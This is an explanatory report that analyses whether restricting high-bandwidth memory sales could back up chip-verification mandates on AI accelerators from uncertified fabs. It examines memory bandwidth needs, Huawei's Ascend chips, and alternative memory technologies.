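# High-bandwidth memory supply as a backstop against AI accelerators from uncertified fabs

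## What the memory backstop is meant to do

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast memory that sits beside the processor in most chips built for artificial intelligence. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make 97% of it, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). In December 2024 the United States restricted HBM sales to China, the first of eight measures that the Washington think tank CSIS lists in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

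Controlling the supply of HBM may also serve a purpose that the export rule was not designed for. Several proposals for governing AI would require fabs, the factories that make AI chips, to build in features that let outsiders check a chip's location and activity or switch it off. A fab outside such a scheme would leave these features out. But that fab makes only the processor, and its customer still needs HBM. If the three companies that sell HBM refuse to supply it, the processor may never become a working AI chip. Control of memory would then be a backstop, a second control meant to catch chips that the rules on fabs miss.

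### The parts of an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip built for AI work. It contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and the memory that supplies them with data. Different kinds of firms make the logic dies and the memory, which are combined only near the end of production.

Nvidia and AMD design logic dies for accelerators they sell, while Google and Amazon design them for accelerators in their own data centres. Google has help from Broadcom, and Amazon from Marvell, Alchip and others, according to the research group Epoch AI. A foundry, which is a fab that manufactures other companies' designs, then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, each of which yields many dies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced dies, and SMIC is China's leading foundry. A die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so newer accelerators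 place several side by side.

Memory makers separately produce dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer, pile them up and run tiny vertical wires through the pile. The bottom layer, called the base die, connects the memory to the processor. The finished pile is called a stack, which is the unit that memory makers sell and that anyone controlling the trade would count.

A packaging plant joins the logic dies and the memory stacks by setting them side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon crossed by dense copper wiring. HBM needs thousands of connections, more than an ordinary circuit board has room for, so the memory has to go inside the package and can't be added later as it can in a desktop PC. Epoch AI describes Nvidia's Blackwell as having two large logic dies and eight stacks. TSMC also dominates packaging for leading accelerators, though China has large packaging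 firms of its own, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian.

AI Frontiers points out that a government can restrict HBM separately because it comes from different plants and is joined to the processor late in production. Memory also accounts for most of the spending on AI chip components. Epoch AI estimates that its share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic dies stayed near 13–14%. HBM is also a far better marker of AI work than advanced logic. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Some of the production lines for those dies also make phone chips, so an order for advanced wafers could be for many kinds of product, while an HBM order is probably for an accelerator.

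### What a foundry mandate would require

A foundry mandate requires fabs to build specified verification or control features into the AI chips they make. A certified fab is a logic-chip plant that admits inspectors and follows the mandate. An uncertified fab refuses to do one or both.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more ambitious sets of features. Its design would seal the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would sit between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. The guarantee processor could sign statements about the work done inside, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. It could also require a current licence before running large jobs, and stop the chip if the owner missed a regular firmware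 update, due every three months, for example. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the keys that make the signatures credible.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes starting with a unique ID for each advanced chip and a registry of owners, then adding hardware features later. One feature is a location check, in which a server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply, which takes longer if the chip has moved farther away. Another would cap how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can join them into a large cluster.

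No certification of this kind exists yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes a rule that new AI chips carry such mechanisms, with checks that they do. It grades the rule "low" on technological readiness, its label for measures without working prototypes, and puts fab inspections one grade higher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the chips in use. Ansari worries that chipmaking may have spread to more countries by then, which would weaken the mandate.

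The mandate works only on chips whose makers comply with it. An expired licence stops a chip only if the chip has a circuit that checks for the licence, and a chip without the right key can't respond correctly to a location check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore say that remote location checks require a secure supply chain that delivers chips with the correct mechanism and enough protection against tampering. Belfield argues that the countries that would sign the agreement can require such features because they make all of the latest chips. That power would not cover a logic die made elsewhere.

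*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt AI chip production at any plant where monitoring is not feasible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime with much the same rule. But a country that has refused to join is unlikely to halt production at its own fab. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and leave out sovereignty. They also judge that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today. If they are right, the main concern is a known, uncertified fab that inspectors cannot enter.

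The largest real case is in China, where Huawei designs the Ascend line of accelerators and SMIC makes a growing share of their logic dies. SMIC and Huawei serve here as stand-ins for an uncertified fab and its customer, because US export controls already put them in roughly that position by denying them the best chipmaking tools and foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s.

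Export controls are an imperfect stand-in for a mandate because they depend on where the buyer is, while a mandate would depend on which fab made the processor. Also, many of the logic dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, reportedly came from TSMC, through a shell company. Huawei's output up to then therefore overstates what a fab outside the scheme managed alone.

### Three things a backstop might do

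A company in Huawei's position can design, fabricate and package AI chips domestically, though less well than the leading companies. But it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI calls the key bottleneck in Huawei's production. This shortage is the reason for placing a backstop on memory supply. The backstop's purpose is less clear, because the term could mean preventing anyone from building uncertified accelerators, limiting how many they build, or revealing that they are building them.

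Prevention is the hardest goal for the backstop to meet. The draft treaty sets its threshold for monitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents, partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit for prohibited training runs. Sixteen accelerators with eight memory stacks each contain 128 stacks, and a stack is about the size of a fingernail. Probably no control on a mass-produced part could be tight enough to keep so few from being diverted.

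Memory supply limits how many accelerators a maker can produce. Suppose a maker can get *S* stacks and puts *k* of them in each accelerator, and a share *y* of its finished packages work (the yield). It can then produce *S* × *y* / *k* working accelerators. With a million stacks, eight per accelerator, and the 80% yield that Epoch AI assumes for packaging the Ascend 910C, it would have 100,000 accelerators. Another 5,000 smuggled stacks would add only 500. Memory supply limits total computing power only loosely, because chips differ in how much computing power they have per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI estimates that this ratio is 2.7 times as high for Nvidia's 2026 chips as for Huawei's. A maker short of memory could try to raise this ratio, but it would need more wafers from its fab.

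Memory sales could reveal uncertified accelerators even if the memory makers refused no orders. If they reported their customers and quantities to an inspectorate, an order from a company with no certified accelerators to put the memory in would stand out. So would a gap between the number of stacks sold and the number in registered accelerators. The draft treaty would start tracking new AI chips when the memory and logic plants make the parts, and it names large HBM capacity as one feature that distinguishes today's AI chips from other kinds. Epoch AI has already tried a cruder method, estimating HBM smuggling from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls the result highly speculative.

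Even a rough warning from memory orders would be useful, because they come before the data centre is built, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden data centres become intractable to detect as they get smaller.

### The argument in four premises

The case for the backstop rests on four premises:

1. An accelerator worth catching needs HBM.
2. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron can supply enough of it.
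3. Governments can make those firms supply only certified accelerators, and the memory stays where the firms sold it.
4. What still gets through is too little to matter.

Accelerators need HBM because without fast memory, their arithmetic units sit waiting for data. AI Frontiers reports that every major AI chip maker uses it, including Huawei. But Huawei has also begun making an accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, that Epoch AI believes does not use HBM. The premise that accelerators need HBM would be false if someone could build, in quantity, accelerators that used other memory and still did the work the mandate exists to govern. The backstop would then fail at all three of its jobs, since the maker would never have to approach an HBM supplier.

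Three firms hold 97% of the world market for HBM, but the remaining few percent might be enough for one determined customer. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started to produce HBM. If CXMT or anyone else outside the scheme could ship enough usable HBM to equip a large fleet of accelerators, the premise that only three firms can supply enough would be false, and the backstop could no longer prevent such a fleet from being built. HBM supply would still limit the fleet's size, but the limit would depend on the outside supplier's output, and foreign inspectors would learn nothing from orders placed with that supplier.

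The South Korean and US governments would both need to act to bind the three firms, since SK hynix and Samsung have their headquarters in South Korea and Micron has its in the United States. The December 2024 rule shows that a government can put conditions on HBM sales, though its conditions depend on the buyer's country and not on certification. Memory could also be diverted after the sale, because a buyer can resell a stack or remove it from the product it came in. The premise would be false if either government declined to act, or if large numbers of stacks sold for certified accelerators ended up in uncertified ones.

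The accelerators that slipped through would matter, and the premise would be false, if together they could train or run the AI systems that the mandate exists to govern. Whether the amount looks small depends greatly on what it is compared with. Huawei's estimated 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 are less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia, but 55,000 times the size of the cluster at which the draft treaty's monitoring begins.

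## Why AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory

A processor with slow memory computes the same answers as one with HBM, but its arithmetic units sit idle more of the time. The resulting slowdown is small in some stages of AI work, while in others memory speed almost entirely determines how fast the processor runs. The first premise, that an accelerator worth catching needs HBM, is therefore stronger for some uses than for others.

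### How stacking makes memory fast

A memory's bandwidth is the number of its data connections multiplied by the speed of each one. A DDR5 module, the kind of memory in ordinary servers, has 64 connections that each carry 6.4 gigabits a second, for a total of 51 gigabytes a second (GB/s). A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048 connections of the same speed, for a total of 1,638 GB/s. Both totals come from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

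Stacking makes room for these connections. The vertical wires give each DRAM die its own path down to the base die, so many dies can send data at once. The interposer then carries the data the last few millimetres to the processor. Short wires also save power. Matching the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack would take 32 DDR5 modules, which by Ma and Patterson's rough figures would draw 384 watts, compared with 40 watts for the stack.

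Memory connections have to leave the logic die at its edge, where space is also scarce. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each millimetre of edge carries 68 GB/s on an Nvidia H100, which uses HBM3. Its estimates are 22 GB/s for GDDR7, used in gaming graphics cards, and 8 GB/s for LPDDR5X, used in phones and laptops. A square die at the size limit of about 850 square millimetres has some 117 millimetres of edge. If memory connections filled all of it, HBM3 could supply about 8 terabytes a second (TB/s), GDDR7 2.6 TB/s and LPDDR5X 0.9 TB/s. A designer can exceed these totals by putting more dies in the package, at extra cost.

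The industry has raised HBM's speed mostly by running each connection faster. HBM4 instead doubles the number of connections. Ma and Patterson give these figures for the last four generations:

| Generation | Year introduced | Data connections | Speed of each (gigabits/s) | Bandwidth per stack (TB/s) | Maximum capacity per stack (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 0.46 | 24 |
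| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 0.82 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1.25 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2.05 | 64 |

Products can fall short of these figures or beat them. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, lists HBM3E stacks of 24 to 36 GB and HBM4 parts that reach 3.3 TB/s (Siemens, 2026). Nvidia's Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks with a total bandwidth of 22 TB/s, or 2.75 TB/s per stack.

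### The roofline model

Engineers use a simple formula, the roofline model, to work out whether memory or arithmetic limits a task. *RooflineBench* (2026) states it in this form:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

"Operations per byte" means the amount of arithmetic a task does for each byte it moves to or from memory. On a graph, attainable speed rises in a straight line as operations per byte increase, then levels off at the chip's peak speed.

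An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and move 3.35 TB/s to and from memory, according to *All About Rooflines* in How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook from Google DeepMind. A task must therefore do about 295 operations per byte moved to use all of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A task that does only two operations per byte can use at most 0.7% of that capacity, and doubling the memory bandwidth would double its speed. Faster memory would not speed up a task that does 1,000 operations per byte, because arithmetic is already the limit.

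Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying tokens (words or pieces of words) by its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. For each token being processed, the chip does one multiplication and one addition with every parameter it fetches from memory. If each parameter takes up two bytes, the chip does about one operation per byte fetched when it processes one token, and about 300 when it processes 300 tokens together. How To Scale Your Model gives the rule of thumb that a GPU must process roughly 300 tokens at a time before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits its speed. This threshold has tended to rise because Nvidia's chips gained arithmetic speed faster than bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that 64-bit arithmetic speed grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth grew 17-fold.

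Running a language model involves two stages that fall on opposite sides of this threshold. In prefill, the model reads the prompt and can process all its tokens together, so a thousand-token prompt involves many operations per byte. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts decode for a single user at one to two operations per byte.

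Zhang and colleagues simulated a 176-billion-parameter model running on eight H100s and lowered the memory bandwidth while leaving the rest of each chip unchanged. Cutting bandwidth by 40%, to 2 TB/s, made prefill only 17% slower. At 1.5 TB/s, less than half the original bandwidth, prefill was 32% slower. Most of the slowdown came from minor steps that do little arithmetic per byte, rather than from the large multiplications. For decode, with 64 requests running together, they instead removed half of each chip's arithmetic cores, which made it only 22% slower.

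### Decode for one user and for many

DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, gives a sense of the speeds involved. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to a few of them. As a result, it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

At one byte per parameter, a chip has to fetch 37 GB from memory for every token it writes. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably lacks HBM, has a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, so it can give a single user at most 43 tokens a second. The limit is 108 tokens a second for the Ascend 950DT, which has HBM and a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, and 216 for Nvidia's B300, which has 8 TB/s.

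Even the lowest of these speeds is usable. Zhao and colleagues consider about 20 tokens a second more than sufficient for personal use. Slow decoding is a bigger problem when a model reasons at length before it answers. Writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take nearly eight minutes at 43 tokens a second and about a minute and a half at 216.

An operator can also spread the model over several chips to combine their bandwidth. In principle, five chips with 1.6 TB/s each would match one with 8 TB/s. But the chips must then exchange data for every token, and the network between them may limit the speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with a common type of data-centre link, which carries 400 gigabits a second, communication alone would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens a second. With the much faster links inside Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200 tokens a second.

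Operators of large models usually batch requests from many users, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to all of them. Suppose the chip can do 1 PFLOPS (a million billion operations a second) of 8-bit arithmetic, which is Epoch AI's figure for the 950DT. Each token needs two operations per parameter, or 74 billion in total, which take 74 microseconds. At 1.6 TB/s, fetching the parameters takes 23 milliseconds, so the chip needs a batch of about 310 requests to keep its arithmetic units busy. At 4 TB/s, the fetch takes 9 milliseconds and 125 requests are enough.

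With full batches, each chip would produce about 13,500 tokens a second. The chip with slower memory would serve 310 users at 43 tokens a second each, and the other would serve 125 users at 108 each. The difference would hardly matter to an operator with a lot of work and nobody waiting for the answers.

This calculation leaves out the KV cache, and so it flatters slow memory. The KV cache is a store of intermediate results (called keys and values) for all the earlier tokens in a conversation, which saves the model from computing them again for each new token. The chip has to read it at every step, so the least time per token becomes, as in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026):

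time per token ≥ (bytes of parameters + bytes of KV cache) / memory bandwidth

For one user with a short conversation, the cache changes little. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens adds 0.28 GB to the 37 GB of parameters. But each user needs a separate cache, while the parameters can be shared, and imec's *What is your GPU* describes reading caches as always limited by bandwidth when there are many users or long conversations. In the example, 310 such conversations add 87 GB. Each step at 1.6 TB/s then takes 78 milliseconds instead of 23, every user drops to about 13 tokens a second, and the chip's total falls from 13,500 tokens a second to about 4,000. At 4 TB/s, 125 users with the same conversations could still get up to 55 tokens a second each, or 6,900 in all, so the two chips' totals are no longer equal.

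A bigger batch would not make up for the slower chip's disadvantage, because each new user adds another cache to read. The chips would also run out of memory. They have to store all 671 billion parameters, not only the 37 billion used for each token, and the 310 caches bring the total to 758 GB. That would nearly fill six 950PRs, which hold 128 GB each. DeepSeek-V3's cache is also unusually compact. Meta's Llama-3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token, seven times as much, according to Zhao and colleagues.

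The example also makes slow memory look better than it is by underestimating how much data mixture-of-experts models must read. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so with a large batch the chips must fetch nearly all the parameters at each step. The blog post *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) includes this effect in its version of the calculation. For DeepSeek-V3, it means reading 671 GB per step instead of 37 GB. Filling the arithmetic units would then take about 5,700 requests per copy of the model at 1.6 TB/s, or 2,300 at 4 TB/s, even with no KV cache. A popular chatbot may have that many users at once, but a small operator would not.

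### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of existing text, so the chips can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel, as in prefill. ACM Queue gives this efficient use of hardware as one reason for the success of today's model designs. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, 128 GPUs share a batch of two million tokens, or about 16,000 each. With parameter tables 8,192 numbers on a side, the textbook's formula gives about 3,300 operations per byte, eleven times what an H100 needs to be limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. Real chips do somewhat fewer operations per byte because they process large tables in pieces and fetch some data more than once.

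A chip with slow memory should therefore lose the least performance in pretraining. Some loss is still likely, perhaps similar in size to that in the simulated prefill, because pretraining includes the same minor steps that slowed prefill. This is a real weakness in the premise, since large training runs are among the main things a foundry mandate is supposed to control.

Training now also includes a good deal of reinforcement learning, where the case for high-bandwidth memory is stronger. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is mostly decode. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which writing the attempts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time. The share grows with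 the length of the attempts. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with attempts of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies HBM bandwidth as the main limit on writing the attempts.

Comparing two Nvidia chips can separate the value of bandwidth from the value of arithmetic. The H20 has 4 TB/s of bandwidth and performs 148 trillion operations a second, while the H800 has 3.35 TB/s and nearly seven times the arithmetic. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared them at rental prices of $1.85 and $5.28 an hour. The H20 generated 2.72 times as much text per dollar as the H800, which did 3.12 times as much parameter updating per dollar. The H20 offers about 3.4 times the bandwidth per dollar, so bandwidth explains most of its lead in generating text, though the lead is somewhat smaller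 than the bandwidth advantage. Both chips use HBM, so the comparison can't show how a chip with much less bandwidth than either would perform.

Reinforcement learning for agents, which use tools and act over many turns, depends less on bandwidth. Each turn brings new text for the model to read, so prefill makes up more of the work. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2025) compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On a mathematics task with few turns and long answers, the H20s finished in 49–79% of the H800s' time. On a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s finished in as little as 53% of the H20s' time. In a software engineering task, reading and writing text together took only 54% of each training step. Much of the rest was spent updating the parameters and setting up the agent's environments.

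Batching also helps, since no user is waiting for the attempts. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent collected four times as many attempts on the same hardware, and it took only 1.74 times as long. With a different model and training method, the same increase took 2.93 times as long. They list KV-cache reading, memory capacity and attempts of uneven length among the things that eventually stop the gains.

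### What slower memory costs

An accelerator can work without HBM. Zhao and colleagues report that the complete DeepSeek-V3 runs on a server costing about $10,000, with a single consumer graphics card, at nearly 20 tokens a second, which is enough for one user. A company serving millions of people would need a huge number of such servers, and the obstacle would be the money, power and space they require.

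For some work, cheaper memory might even save money. Zhang and colleagues designed a prefill chip with 2 TB/s of GDDR7 bandwidth and almost twice an H100's arithmetic throughput. In simulation, it was 8% faster than an H100 at prefill and reached 80% of the H100's speed at decode, and its die and memory would cost 52% less. The saving depends on their assumption that HBM3 costs $9 per gigabyte and GDDR7 $3, but Ma and Patterson find that HBM's price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025.

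A maker with an uncertified fab could not simply copy this design, because its extra arithmetic capacity comes from a TSMC 4-nanometre process that a fab like SMIC can't match. The design also competes with the H100, which dates from 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 has four times the design's bandwidth, and matching the B300 with GDDR7 would take about 360 millimetres of die edge, three times what the largest possible die has.

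Cutting off HBM therefore raises the cost of some kinds of AI work more than others. The increase is probably modest for pretraining and for reading long prompts. It is much larger for long conversations, long chains of reasoning, and the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length. A customer willing to buy more chips, use more electricity and wait longer could still do all of this work without HBM.

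## Accelerators built with slower or different memory

Huawei already sells an accelerator with slower memory, the Ascend 950PR, which has been in mass production since early 2026. It has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, half that of the company's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, which has the same capacity. The Ascend 950DT combines the same compute dies as the 950PR with 144 GB of faster memory, at 4 TB/s. The 950PR and 950DT differ in little except memory, so comparing them shows fairly clearly what a maker loses without standard HBM.

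### A slow and a fast version of one chip

Huawei's Xu (2025) announced both chips in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. He assigned the 950PR to prefill and to recommendation systems, which choose products or videos for each user, and the 950DT to decode and training. Both chips connect to others at 2 TB/s, so Huawei apparently thinks that training benefits from the 950DT's faster memory, even though the large multiplications of pretraining don't depend much on memory speed.

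The table compares the pair with two Nvidia products, and most of its figures come from Epoch AI. The last column gives the number of operations per byte at which memory stops limiting the speed of 4-bit computation.

| Accelerator | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 4-bit arithmetic (PFLOPS) | Operations per byte needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Uncertain, probably close to LPDDR | 128 | 1.6 | 2 | 1,250 |
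| Ascend 950DT | Huawei's own HBM | 144 | 4 | 2 | 500 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | GDDR7 | 96 | 1.6 | 2 | 1,250 |
| Nvidia B300 | HBM3E | 288 | 8 | 13.5 | 1,690 |

The B300 has five times the 950PR's memory bandwidth but almost seven times its arithmetic speed, so the 950PR needs fewer operations per byte to run at full speed. In 8-bit work the 950PR needs 625 operations per byte, close to the H100's 590. An uncertified fab probably uses an older process and makes weaker logic dies, which need less bandwidth to run at full speed. The first premise is therefore weakest for the makers that the backstop targets.

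In prefill, the 950PR should run nearly as fast as the 950DT, which on paper is about half as fast as an H100. In decode, when there are few users or the conversations are long, the 950PR could run at as little as 40% of the 950DT's speed, which is the ratio of their bandwidths.

Huawei's Atlas 350 card shows how much the choice of task matters. It uses a cut-down 950PR with 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, the company advertises 2.87 times the 4-bit arithmetic throughput of Nvidia's H20, though nobody can check this comparison because the H20 has no 4-bit mode. But the H20 has 4 TB/s of bandwidth, 2.86 times that of the Atlas 350. A customer would want the Atlas 350 for processing prompts and the H20 for generating answers.

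Using slower memory also saves the maker the high cost of HBM. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, in the summer of 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That was 20–50% more than it had quoted two months earlier, because HBM had become more expensive. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT would match the B300 in bandwidth per dollar. At the new price, it offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

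### What memory the 950PR uses

It is unclear whether the 950PR uses HBM. Huawei calls the chip's memory HiBL 1.0, and Xu described it as a proprietary, low-cost HBM. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported in September 2026 that Huawei had not disclosed where or how it makes the memory.

Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the kind used in phones. When Huawei began mass production, CXMT was making too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of accelerators but plenty of LPDDR. A purported photograph of the chip also shows what look like memory modules too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Epoch AI writes "likely" when it discusses the design but treats the memory as plain LPDDR when it estimates production. It also says CXMT may have designed something special for Huawei, since a memory with one supplier and one customer does not have to follow an industry standard.

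The published figures suggest a special memory design. The full chip has 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, which would match eight modules of 16 GB and 0.2 TB/s each. The cut-down version has 112 GB and 1.4 TB/s, which would match seven. Such a module would be very slow for HBM, with less than half the bandwidth of a stack of HBM2E, a generation that dates from 2019.

Ordinary LPDDR doesn't fit well either. Zhang and colleagues estimate that LPDDR5X supplies 8 GB/s per millimetre of die edge, so 1.6 TB/s would need 200 millimetres. The 950's two compute dies measure about 400 square millimetres each. If they are square, they have about 160 millimetres of edge in total. Huawei could run some of the connections through other dies in the package, or the memory could have more connections than phone memory and fewer than HBM.

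If HiBL is a kind of LPDDR, the 950PR is a counterexample to the premise that an accelerator worth catching needs HBM. If HiBL is a crude Chinese HBM, the chip is evidence against the premise that only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron can supply enough HBM. In either case, if the memory comes from CXMT, a refusal by those three firms would not stop Huawei from making the chip.

### LPDDR and GDDR7

LPDDR offers a lot of capacity at a low price and low power, but each connection is slow. At 10.7 gigabits a second per connection, reaching 1.6 TB/s takes about 1,200 connections, and reaching 8 TB/s would take about 6,000. LPDDR suits prefill, recommendation and probably much of pretraining, with a modest loss of speed. It can also generate text for individual users at a readable pace, but it is poorly suited to serving many long conversations at once.

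Governments could hardly keep LPDDR from a determined accelerator maker. A 950PR has 128 GB of memory, about as much as eleven phones with 12 GB each. TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026) cites an estimate that Apple's China-related phones need 600 million gigabytes, enough for 4.7 million 950PRs. In a market of that size, an inspector would have almost no evidence to help find the memory meant for accelerators.

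CXMT would be outside any agreement among the three HBM makers. It had 9.5% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. Its new LPDDR6, which first appeared in a folding phone from Xiaomi, has up to 60% more peak bandwidth than LPDDR5X in the company's own tests. Scarcity may limit the use of this memory in accelerators more than controls do, because CXMT has reportedly sold all its capacity through 2027. But if Huawei can outbid the phone makers, it could get more LPDDR than HBM from the same factory space. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* puts an HBM3 die at three to four times the size of an ordinary LPDDR5 die.

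GDDR7, the memory used in gaming graphics cards, has fewer connections than HBM but runs each one much faster. The server version of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 reaches 1.6 TB/s over 512 connections, a quarter as many as one HBM4 stack has, with each running at 25 gigabits a second. The memory chips sit on an ordinary circuit board, so the maker needs no interposer. Epoch AI considers the card a closer match for the 950PR than the B300 is, and would not be surprised if American AI companies were using it for prefill. In September 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a more powerful prefill chip that also uses GDDR7.

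Capacity is the main drawback of GDDR7. The RTX Pro 6000 needs 32 memory chips, on both sides of the board, to reach 96 GB. Seven cards could hold DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter, but that would leave only about 1 GB in total for all users' caches, so an operator would need at least eight. The cards also lack Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip links and exchange data at about 64 GB/s each way, compared with 900 GB/s inside a Blackwell rack. The slower connection makes it hard to pool the cards' memory bandwidth for decode, although a company designing its own accelerator could add faster links.

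GDDR7 would be easier to control than LPDDR because its established makers are the same three firms that dominate HBM, and phones and office computers don't use it. Those firms could refuse to sell it to makers of uncertified accelerators without much effect on anyone but gamers. The weak point is that a maker refused new chips could try to salvage them from graphics cards. Workshops in China already take gaming cards apart and rebuild them with twice the memory. Salvaging 32 chips per accelerator would be slow and expensive on a large scale, but it might be worthwhile for a small cluster.

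### Memory inside the logic die

A designer can also build memory into the logic die, using the same kind of transistors as the arithmetic units. This memory, SRAM, is far faster than HBM because the data never leave the die. The American company Cerebras makes the WSE-3, a single chip made from almost a whole wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, that runs on it at more than 1,000 tokens a second.

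SRAM takes up more silicon than DRAM because it usually needs six transistors per bit, while DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor. The WSE-3 averages about 1 MB of SRAM per square millimetre, since arithmetic and wiring also take up area. At that density, the two compute dies of an Ascend 950 would hold roughly 0.8 GB. Storing DeepSeek-V3 would take almost 900 such packages, compared with six 950PRs. The caches for the 310 short conversations in the earlier example would take about 110 more.

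Cerebras relies on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, but SRAM does not require one so advanced. Groq, another American company, made its first chip on a 14-nanometre process, which SMIC can also manage. Each chip has 230 MB of SRAM, and Groq used 576 chips to run a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. SRAM cells have also shrunk much less than other circuits in recent generations of chipmaking, so an old process is less of a disadvantage in making them.

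The memory backstop does not constrain accelerators that use SRAM instead of HBM, because the fab that makes the processor also makes the SRAM, so no second supplier can refuse the order. Such a maker is limited by its supply of logic wafers, which it would use up very quickly. For a company in Huawei's position, SRAM therefore makes sense mainly for work where speed is worth a high price, such as fast reasoning for a few users, or a small model that fits on a manageable number of chips. Replacing HBM across a large fleet would take many times SMIC's current output.

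### DRAM bonded to the processor

Hybrid bonding joins two dies by fusing copper pads on one to copper pads on the other. If one die is DRAM and the other is logic, data can cross anywhere on the surface, which has room for far more connections than the edge. Epoch AI explains that Huawei finds this attractive because doubling a die's width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge, while the number of possible connections across the face also quadruples.

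A 400-square-millimetre die with pads 10 micrometres apart would have about 4 million pads. If only 1% of them carried data, each at a slow 1 gigabit a second, the total bandwidth would be roughly 5 TB/s, more than the 950DT's entire memory bandwidth.

Capacity is again a problem, though less so than for SRAM. CXMT's DDR5 dies store about 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre, so one layer of DRAM over a 400-square-millimetre die would hold about 12 GB. A package with two such dies would need five or six layers to match the 950PR's 128 GB. Each extra layer adds another chance that a bad bond will ruin everything beneath it. The layers also trap heat from a processor that draws hundreds of watts, and hot DRAM loses its contents faster, so the chip must refresh it more often.

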